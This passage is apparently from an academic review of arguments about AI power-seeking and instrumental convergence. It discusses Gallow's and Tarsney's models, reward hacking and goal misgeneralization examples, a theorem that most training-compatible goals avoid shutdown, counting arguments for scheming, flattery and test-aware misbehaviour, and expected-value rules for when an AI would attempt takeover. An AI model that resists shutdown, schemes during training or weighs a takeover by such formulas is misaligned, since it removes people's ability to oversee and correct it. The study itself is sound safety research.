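The risk from random goals may also be large, even though Gallow shows that instrumental rationality adds little to it. He proves that if Sia has *n* options, each leading to different worlds, it chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options, that is at least 25 per cent. If one of the three is to seize power over humanity, the risk is enormous even without instrumental convergence. With ten options, the minimum falls to about 0.2 per cent, but if several of them are plans for seizing power, their probabilities add up.

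### Objections to the draft

Readers raised several objections to *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that Gallow posted online in 2023. One objected that his models contain no action resembling the acquisition of technology or resources. Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one particular model. He also thought that more plans begin by gaining power, because power opens up more choices, but that those plans leave more to chance. He didn't know which of these opposing biases would be stronger.

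The commenter then pointed out that even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans can still begin with "improve technology". It is this second claim that matters for instrumental convergence. The commenter gave the example of an agent that makes small edits to a long list of numbers describing the world, but can first improve its technology to make each later edit ten times as large. In this example, the result of every action is certain and the number of available actions never changes, so neither of the biases Gallow mentioned would apply.

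A smaller version shows how the dispute depends on assumptions about the agent's goals. A robot has two moves to slide a marker along a line. An ordinary move shifts the marker one step left or right, but the robot can instead spend its first move on an upgrade that lets its second move shift the marker ten steps in either direction. There are four possible histories without the upgrade and two with it. If the six histories have independent values from the same distribution, the upgrade is best one time in three, which is as often as a random choice among the three first moves would select it. The upgrade is always best if the robot wants the marker as far as possible in one direction, and never best if it wants the marker to stay in the middle.

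Other commenters therefore attacked the assumption of independence, because an agent that values one world highly will usually value similar worlds highly too. This seems to be the most serious objection to the model, since assuming independence removes the advantage of being able to change the world a great deal, which is what advocates of instrumental convergence have in mind. But the marker example also shows that not all related values favour the upgrade.

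When one reader doubted that the models matched reality, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution over goals he could think of, and asked what his critics would use instead. That is a fair question, because anyone who claims that most goals favour power has to say how they are counting goals. One commenter thought the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training produces, which would make the question empirical.

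### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and he tries to state it precisely. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy available to the agent produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. For example, a robot that can fetch either coffee or tea can make coffee certain, make tea certain or, by choosing at random, split the probability between them in any proportion.

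A random agent, in his sense, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities come from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of the overall assignment. The distribution rules out no range of utility functions. And there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. These conditions are looser than Gallow's, because utilities need not be independent. But the first condition treats every pair of outcomes alike, so it can't reflect that some outcomes are more alike than others.

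Suppose some ranking puts one situation above another, and a random agent must choose between them. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher situation as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

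For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful situation offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the other offers, with room to shift each one in any direction | Absolute |
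| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping some outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion can be illustrated with two cafés, one serving coffee and tea and the other serving coffee, tea and juice. No agent does worse at the second café. An agent whose favourite is juice does better there, and the others are indifferent and pick at random. If no two drinks tie, an agent with random preferences therefore chooses the second café two times in three. Agents that prefer coffee or tea have no reason to favour the second café, so the convergence isn't absolute.

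Interiority removes that exception. In the stronger situation, the agent can take whatever lottery it would have chosen in the weaker one and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others therefore chooses the stronger situation. An all-purpose resource such as money or energy might have this effect.

Permuted inclusion allows one situation to count as more powerful than another even though they offer different things. This flexibility weakens the result, as an example from Tarsney shows. One path leads to a single lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other path lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B in the first path's lottery produces one of the second path's lotteries, so the second path counts as more powerful.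 But an agent takes the first path if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A. These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery never changes which path the agent takes.

Under permuted interiority, a random agent is more likely to choose the stronger situation than the weaker one. If we swap which outcomes the weaker situation makes likely, a random agent is equally likely to prefer the original or the swapped version. Every agent prefers the stronger situation to the swapped version, so those who prefer the swapped version to the original also prefer the stronger situation to the original. So do agents who only slightly prefer the original to the swapped version, which brings the total to more than half. Convergence still isn't absolute, because some agents strongly want an outcome that only the weaker situation makes likely.

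### Whether the results are trivial

Gallow had warned that under some definitions, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but points out that his definitions don't depend on what the agent wants and that the results bear on what agents would risk for power.

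Suppose a robot faces three equally likely outcomes, and a resource would let it raise the chance of any one of them by ten percentage points, taking five from each of the others. A robot that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 has an expected utility of 0.33 without the resource and 0.43 with it. To get the resource, it would accept a risk of up to about 23 per cent of ending up with an outcome worth nothing. A robot that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 goes from 0.67 to 0.72, and would accept a risk of only about 7 per cent. The result therefore supports claims about goal pursuit as well as goal realization, although how much risk an agent would accept to gain power still depends on what it wants.

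Tarsney also uses the definitions to derive part of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, namely whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get about the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much power. Free information never takes a lottery away, because the agent can ignore it. General resources may improve the agent's position in every direction. He admits that each case is somewhat idealised. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them.

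### Why no ranking can be complete

Tarsney proves, given only his three conditions, that no looser measure of power that ranks every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent in general. With three outcomes, the proof compares two situations. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/2 on each of the other two. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 on each of the other two.

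Suppose an agent values each of three outcomes at either 0 or 1. It is easy to please if it values two of them at 1, and hard to please if it values only one at 1.

| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 3/5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 | Strike out |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 | Raise |

The first agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If nearly all random agents are easy to please, nearly all choose to eliminate an outcome, whereas if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all choose to make one more likely. Both populations can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking of the two situations is wrong for one of the populations.

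He considers a natural candidate for a complete measure, which takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability with which the agent could reach an outcome in that set, and averages the results. In this example the measure is about 0.69 for striking out and 0.65 for raising, so it would predict the wrong choice for agents that are hard to please.

With more information about the agent, an observer can make the prediction again. An agent chooses to strike out an outcome whenever the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst outcome's to the best's. If the three utilities are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the agent makes that choice with probability two-thirds. This probability depends on the assumed distribution of utilities, which an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals doesn't have.

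### Absolute power and rivals

The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would want it, because it gives each a utility of 1. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

An agent would not necessarily try to seize power. Suppose that success is worth 1 to it and failure is worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.2, it does better by trying when the chance of success is above 20 per cent. If they are worth 0.95, the chance has to be above 95 per cent. An agent that is easy to please, or that people already treat well, may therefore have little to gain by trying.

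Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power. Pursuing power in such a world brings serious risks and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether one system could get far ahead of all the others, which is a question about the world rather than the agent's goals.

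He also considers agents that dislike seeking power, whatever they could do with it. A strong enough dislike would outweigh any benefit, so no kind of power would be absolutely convergent for such agents. He suggests that weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. That is reasonable under complete ignorance, but it no longer applies if developers have trained the agent to avoid seeking power and there is reason to think the training worked.

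One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person would have the power to get mushrooms only if nobody else could prevent it. Tarsney leaves the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal to later work, so his theorems don't cover catastrophic goal pursuit.

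### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the word "power". Gallow and Tarsney both find that random goals tend to favour keeping options open. Gallow doesn't count this as a bias towards power in any natural sense, while Tarsney treats power as a wider range of possible lotteries. Gallow adds that having more options can be a burden, because they take time to study and may make others resentful. In Tarsney's framework, such burdens change the lotteries on offer, so the situation with more options may no longer include everything the other one offers. His theorems still hold, but they apply to fewer real choices.

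Tarsney and Gallow disagree more deeply about when two outcomes are the same. Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that an idle agent can produce the same outcome as a dead one. In Gallow's model these are different worlds, and Sia might prefer either. One option's outcomes can never include another's in his model, so Tarsney's first two kinds of power never apply to it. Gallow defends this approach with the example of the machine that calculates digits of pi. He argues that when we ask whether it would stop to use people's atoms for something else, we should not rule out in advance that it would prefer to keep calculating.

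Which description is better depends on the agent. If a coffee robot's objective includes only coffee, being idle and being destroyed are equally worthless to it, and Tarsney's description fits. If an agent also cares about how it gets its results, Gallow's description fits better, although it goes too far by treating every detail of a history as equally important.

Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work that the argument for power-seeking needs stronger assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what they want. He also asks its defenders to say exactly what they mean by power. Tarsney's incompleteness result supports both points, although Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument. He says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he adds that to estimate the chance that it would do so when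 success was unlikely and failure would leave it worse off, researchers would need a well-supported account of that particular agent's likely goals.

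## Whether training produces the goals the argument needs

Tarsney calls for an account of a particular agent's goals. Giving one requires looking at the agent's training, because developers don't draw goals at random but adjust a network repeatedly until it does well at the tasks they set. For the argument from power-seeking to work, this process must produce systems that pursue goals fairly consistently. Power must also help the systems achieve those goals, and concern for people must not hold them back.

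### Do trained systems pursue goals at all?

Omohundro's example of an agent that drives in circles between three cities shows why some people expect advanced systems to have consistent preferences. A taxi driver could charge the agent a dollar for each leg and return it to its starting point three dollars poorer. In more general versions of the argument, any agent is open to such losses unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. On this argument, advanced systems will avoid these losses, so they will behave as maximisers and have goals in the sense that matters.

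Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion is almost empty. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. Nobody can exploit this robot. To predict power-seeking, one has to add the assumption that the utility function concerns something like the number of paperclips in the world, and the threat of exploitation gives no reason to assume that.

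*There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, attacks an earlier step in the argument. Suppose a robot prefers coffee with a biscuit to plain coffee, but has no preference between tea and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because tea would need the same utility as two things of unequal utility. The robot might therefore swap its coffee and biscuit for tea, then the tea for plain coffee, and lose the biscuit for nothing. It can avoid such exploitation without becoming a utility maximiser if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

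Adam Bales also concludes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the argument fails, and the survey by Bales and colleagues leaves open whether AI will have goals. A system also loses nothing from an inconsistency that nobody exploits.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen argues for a weaker claim that survives these criticisms, namely that inconsistency is unstable. Somebody who chases ice cream whenever they see it is worse at everything else, and will try to correct the habit. Somebody who ignores free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday. Capable systems plausibly face this pressure to become consistent, but it doesn't determine which goals they end up with. The person who ignores money on Tuesdays could also become consistent by caring less about it on the other six days.

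A more direct reason to expect AI systems to have goals is that goals are useful. Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are well suited to complex tasks, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them without anyone intending it. The engineer Eric Drexler replies that developers could build advanced AI without such goals, and should. Even if he is right that they could, companies that want to sell agents for long projects have a reason to build systems with goals.

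### Two ways to train the wrong goal

Reward misspecification happens when developers reward something other than what they want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a system they had trained on a boat-racing video game. It earned reward for points scored along the course and learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns something that coincides with the intended goal during training but differs from it afterwards. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it earned reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

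Both cases are old and involved small systems that could do little besides play one game. It is also unclear how far the second shows a wrong goal, since the CoinRun agent may just have had a habit of running right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a researcher who considered the evidence for misgeneralization weaker than the evidence for misspecification. The researcher added that one can describe such a system as having learned the wrong goal, but "can't actually say that it has learned a goal".

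Thorstad accepts that both failures occur, and describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough for the argument. In catastrophic underweighting, a system gives far too little weight to human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it may care about people a good deal, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs them. For example, an agent that valued a populated region as much as 101 paperclips would not destroy the region to gain 100 paperclips, but would to gain 1,000. Thorstad argues that no known example of misgeneralization comes close to this severity. That is true of the boat and the coin, but neither system had the means to do serious harm, so their mild results are weak evidence about how wrong their goals were.

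### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind tried to take training into account without assuming that it works. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that ranks the trained agent's action as best in each situation the agent met in training. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

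They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and make six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function.
- Training has picked that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

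The proof swaps rewards, as Turner and colleagues' did. If a goal compatible with training makes shutdown the best choice, the shutdown state's reward must be larger than that of a certain room, because the agent visits the shutdown state only once but could return to the room repeatedly. Swapping the two rewards produces another goal compatible with training, since neither state appeared in training. Under this new goal, the agent stays on because it can collect the larger reward each time it visits the room.

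With *n* such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour staying on, and no two of these goals share a counterpart. So at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine rooms, that is at least 90 per cent. More rooms count if the agent is more patient. If it can stay in a room once it arrives, the rooms it can reach within 22 steps count at a discount rate of 0.9, and those it can reach within 459 steps count at 0.99.

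Much of this aversion to shutdown arises because the model gives the reward for shutdown only once but a room's reward at every step. Suppose the agent can step straight into any of nine rooms and stay there, and the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every room. The chance of this is one in ten billion. In Turner and colleagues' model, where a robot that is off keeps receiving the off state's reward, the chance is one in ten. The ban on negative rewards also matters, since an agent that received a negative reward in every room would have reason to prefer shutdown.

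The random draw is harder to defend. Most reward functions compatible with CoinRun training would send the agent neither to the coin nor to the end of the level in a new layout, because they can assign any reward to places it has never seen. A uniform draw would therefore rarely predict what the agent did. Krakovna and Kramár could answer that they mean to predict only that the agent will avoid shutdown, not which goal it has. But if training favours simple continuations of what it rewarded, it may also favour some attitude to being switched off, and we can't learn which one by counting compatible goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise observes that the result still depends on an idealisation, now about compatibility with training instead of optimal behaviour.

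The theorem is most useful as a guide to what developers should change. It applies when training contains nothing about shutdown. If developers include cases where the agent should accept shutdown, and a new situation leads back to states like the ones in those cases, swapping the rewards may conflict with what the agent learned, in which case the proof no longer works. The danger then lies in situations that differ from training in a way that matters to the agent, such as its first real chance to escape.

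### Counting the goals that training allows

The same reasoning appears without theorems in discussions of scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith observed that a system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since each gives it a reason to behave well in training. In that sense, more of the systems that would earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relied more on a looser version of the argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight without some account of why training would avoid them.

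A draft of an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope inspired Turner's comparison with networks that memorise their examples. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates the comparison with numbers. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that answers those 992 correctly can give any of 19,999 sums for each remaining problem, and the share of such functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. Counting these functions suggests that the network should have failed on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

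Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers successfully trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. Many of these bad networks had settings close to those that ordinary training passes through. Ordinary training ended at a network that was right on 98.5 per cent of new cases, while the bad networks near it scored below 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

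Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. They also deny that a network must have a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. To show that a component called an objective need not make a system pursue that objective flexibly, they imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit flaws in the second program, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators.

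The most important reply to the essay, made by Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth in its comments, is that the argument should count parameter settings instead of functions. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a network's behaviour. Simpler functions correspond to many more parameter settings, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise. This count may still favour schemers, because "pursue some goal or other, and give the right answers meanwhile" could be a simple specification with a great many versions.

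This reply defends the counting argument against the parody, but a commenter on the other side asked what counting still adds once each possibility has a weight. Suppose that one goal is the intended one and 999 others fit the training equally well. Equal weights give the intended goal a chance of 0.1 per cent. If training favours it over each rival by a factor of 1,000, the chance is about 50 per cent, and at a factor of 100,000 it is about 99 per cent. The chance therefore depends on this factor, which is a fact about training. The coin agent is a small example. According to the same commenter, the researchers fixed it by moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the data.

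*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, takes a middle position, using a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is chosen at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two ends are picked at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from anywhere inside the circle. Each method treats the possibilities equally, so "random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how the choice is made. The post argues that the same holds for a random goal.

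A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of minds one could describe. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that very few of the sets of DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether harmlessness is as easy to select for. The author concludes that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers actually train systems. This seems right, and the looser version of Carlsmith's argument is therefore a reason to investigate scheming, not to expect it. It also counts against Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Rejecting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a very low one, and they leave most of their positive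 evidence about training for a later essay.

### Alien goals or human characters

Besides the counting argument, Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument from how training works in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured squirrels that hid nuts long before any squirrel could understand winter, so squirrels have an urge to hide nuts but no wish to pass on their genes. People acquired a taste for sugar before they knew about nutrition, and that taste now leads them to junk food. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, similarly reinforces whatever improves performance soonest. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect training to produce a messy mix of drives that resemble the intended goal only under training conditions.

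They point to flattery as an early sign. Developers want a model to be helpful, but people reward answers they like, and the data doesn't separate "be helpful" from "make the user say you were helpful". Models then flatter users even when the flattery harms them. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, another page of the supplement, a slight difference between an AI's preferences and what people intended is enough for the AI to prefer a world without people.

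The argument depends mostly on that last step. A model that flatters people has a somewhat wrong goal, but it still needs people to flatter. To get from flattery to a preference for human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that a much more capable system would find better ways to satisfy the same drive, as people found sweeter things than fruit. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support their thesis by analogy and offer no theory that data could refute. The objection is partly fair. Flattery fits their account, but they don't specify what pattern of good behaviour would count against it.

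The analogy with natural selection is open to dispute. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training with selective breeding instead, since a breeder decides which behaviour to favour and can select differently when a litter turns out badly. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that strange motives would make a system's behaviour harder to predict, but he is somewhat reassured by how well present systems behave on inputs unlike their training. If alien drives produce that good behaviour, they don't necessarily generalise badly. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that no present system has been able to do without people, so the record of present systems doesn't cover the case they fear.

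In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the pessimists' reasoning "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. The argument is that developers train a model on many different tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general and applies the lesson to the real world. He thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out wrong.

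One of the hidden assumptions he considers most important is that a model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses its actions purely by their results. He writes that Anthropic's researchers find something more complicated. A model first learns from a huge body of human writing, which gives it a range of humanlike motives and characters that he calls personas. Later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone. If so, a model might not consider seizing power even if power would help it achieve its goal.

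Amodei denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he still considers it a serious risk that is hard to remove. He argues that models behave in many strange ways, some of which will be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in stories, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or have a power-hungry character, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind. None of these examples depends on instrumental convergence, so if he is right, refuting that thesis would remove only one source of danger.

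### The charge of a simplified opponent

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei attacks a position nobody holds. He quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that writers describe a machine with one goal only because the example is easier to follow. A machine that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would behave just as dangerously. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, supports Mowshowitz's objection by describing a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things".

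The charge is correct about the number of goals. Suppose a machine values a paperclip at 2 and a staple at 3, and each takes one gram of steel. It will turn all the steel it can get into staples, and it will still do so if we add a third product worth 1, also using one gram. The extra goals protect people only if one of them concerns people and has enough weight.

Amodei could give a good reply, though. The example also shows that a machine with many goals can *act* as if it had one, provided that it judges every action by its results. Amodei's description is therefore consistent with the behaviour his opponents predict, and his main doubt is whether a machine would judge every action that way. He is wrong to call this assumption hidden, since the pessimists argue for it at length, but he can still reject it. A programming model might understand that controlling more computers would raise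 the chance of finishing its software and still go on writing code, because training shaped how it writes code and never gave it the aim of maximising that chance.

Mowshowitz expects this difference to fade. He thinks present models are psychologically complex because that helps them cope with their limits, and that a sufficiently advanced system would in effect act optimally. He also argues that power helps with any goal that doesn't directly conflict with having it, so even a system guided by virtues or rules would want power. This argument relies on the same pressure towards consistency that Gillen describes, but draws a stronger conclusion. Better reasoning might well make a system pursue its values more effectively, but if those values include leaving people in charge, the system would do that more reliably too.

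Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world, and shouldn't demand definitive proof that it will before changing course. This is a weak objection to Amodei's forecast, because people who call catastrophe inevitable owe an argument for it. It is a stronger objection to his policy. Amodei writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices, but he wants stronger evidence before governments impose much more than transparency rules on everyone. Stricter rules would restrain his own company, so he has an interest in how much evidence is required, as well as unusual knowledge of the systems.

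### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Thorstad has a different reason for doubting that training will produce wildly wrong goals. Many classic scenarios involve a machine that takes an instruction literally, as when Russell's system gives everyone tumours in order to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad replies that this worry made sense when people expected to have to write goals as formulas. He draws on *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), in which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models are safer. People can give such an agent its goal in ordinary language, and the model already understands a great deal about what people mean and value.

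He tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, on the grounds that its purpose would be to end suffering and save lives. He also asked about an early case of misgeneralization, in which an agent trained to open chests had learned to collect keys instead, and the model explained why that would be a mistake.

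The argument succeeds against the story that the system would misunderstand its instructions. A system that can read the biomedical literature can also work out that a request for a cure doesn't authorise mass poisoning, so anyone who still predicts the tumours needs to identify another cause. Thorstad also argues that misgeneralization becomes rarer as systems train on a wider range of cases, much as it does in people. The coin agent is small-scale evidence for this.

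But the objection to the coffee-fetching assistant applies here too, because a system can understand a value without acting on it. Thorstad's test shows that GPT-4o can recognise the right answer and will give it when asked, but a system that didn't care about the answer would do the same if training had rewarded it for answering well. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal states to make it believe nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. A model can also explain why flattery is bad for people and still flatter them.

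Defenders of the language argument have a better case if they point to the order in which a model learns. Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy depends on squirrels having acquired their urges before they could understand what the urges were for. A language model acquires the concepts of harm, honesty and consent from text before developers train it to act as an assistant. When that later training rewards considerate answers, it can strengthen the model's existing concept of consideration, which may be easier than building a strange substitute. But the same text also teaches the model what pleases people and what evaluators look for, and training could strengthen those concepts just as easily. Developers who want to strengthen only consideration have to find cases where these concepts lead to different actions, and reward the considerate ones.

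## How much power a system would seek, and at what cost

A system that comes out of training with somewhat wrong goals may seek more power than its developers intended. It wouldn't necessarily try to take control from humanity, just as an employee can want a pay rise without planning to take over the company. A system that weighs its plans will attempt a takeover only if that looks better than its best alternative.

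### The takeover decision rule

Let *p* be the chance, in the system's own estimate, that an attempt would succeed. Let *S*, *F* and *C* be the values it places on success, on failure and on cooperating with people. It attempts takeover only if

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made an early version of this comparison. He argued that a system unsure of winning is less dangerous because it is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try.

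If a successful attack is worth 1 to a system and a failed one is worth 0, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds the value of cooperation. A system with a 40 per cent chance of success would therefore cooperate if cooperation were worth 0.7 to it and attack if cooperation were worth 0.1, even if its abilities and ambition were the same in both cases.

The system may also dislike what it would have to do along the way, such as lying to people or killing them. Call this cost *k*, and suppose that the system bears it whether or not the attempt succeeds. The required chance becomes

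*p* > (*C* + *k* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

| | Cooperation worth 0.7 | Cooperation worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No aversion, failure worth 0 | 70% | 10% |
| Aversion of 0.2, failure worth 0 | 90% | 30% |
| No aversion, failure worth −1 | 85% | 55% |
| Aversion of 0.2, failure worth −1 | 95% | 65% |

With an aversion of 0.4, cooperation at 0.7 and failure at 0, the required chance of success would be 110 per cent, so the system would never try. Thorstad describes two kinds of severe misalignment. A system may give too little weight to human disempowerment, which makes *k* small in the formula, or it may want something else so much that this outweighs any harm to people, which makes *S* very large.

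### Carlsmith's later framework

Carlsmith has since recast the argument about power-seeking around a comparison of this kind. He first sets out what a system needs for the comparison to arise. It must be able to plan, its plans must drive what it does, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then help bring that outcome about. For example, a robot that has five minutes to bring the coffee has no use for a takeover that would take a month.

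Whether such a system would try depends on five things:

- how satisfied it would be with the best plan that doesn't involve takeover (*C*);
- its ambition, meaning how much it values the world it would control afterwards (*S*);
- its inhibitions about the steps it would have to take (*k*);
- its chance of success (*p*);
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it (*F*).

A system's ambition matters here only if it wants the kind of takeover it could actually achieve. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who would gladly rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could gain power only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. This person might have no moral objection to the bombing and still not want the result.

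He finds that the classic arguments, such as Bostrom's, rely heavily on the assumption that some systems will be able to take over very easily and by many different routes. If success is nearly certain, the risk of failure gives the system little reason to hold back. If there are many routes, it can also find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. A system trained never to lie, for instance, might mislead people in some way that its own concept of lying doesn't cover. A slight preference for the world after takeover is then enough to motivate a takeover. This assumption allows Bostrom to describe a machine that has to make only one paperclip but takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so.

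A small risk of failure changes that machine's decision. Suppose it is already 99.9 per cent sure that its paperclip exists, and that a failed takeover would lead people to destroy the paperclip. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.999. A takeover with a 99 per cent chance of success has an expected value of at most 0.99, so the machine does not attempt it.

If a system had only a few routes to takeover, such as breaking into data centres or deceiving its operators, developers would know which behaviour to train against. Carlsmith thinks fairly crude training against obvious misconduct might be enough in some cases. He doesn't think this removes the danger, and he calls the situation extremely scary if takeover would in fact be easy. But he admits that he somewhat neglected these trade-offs in his 2021 report.

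In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a machine that earns a fixed reward at every step for as long as it runs. Suppose the reward is 1, the machine values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the previous one, and people have a 1 per cent chance at each step of shutting it down permanently. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units, and taking over is worth 99, minus any losses from the attempt. The machine attacks if those losses are below about 49 units. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed.

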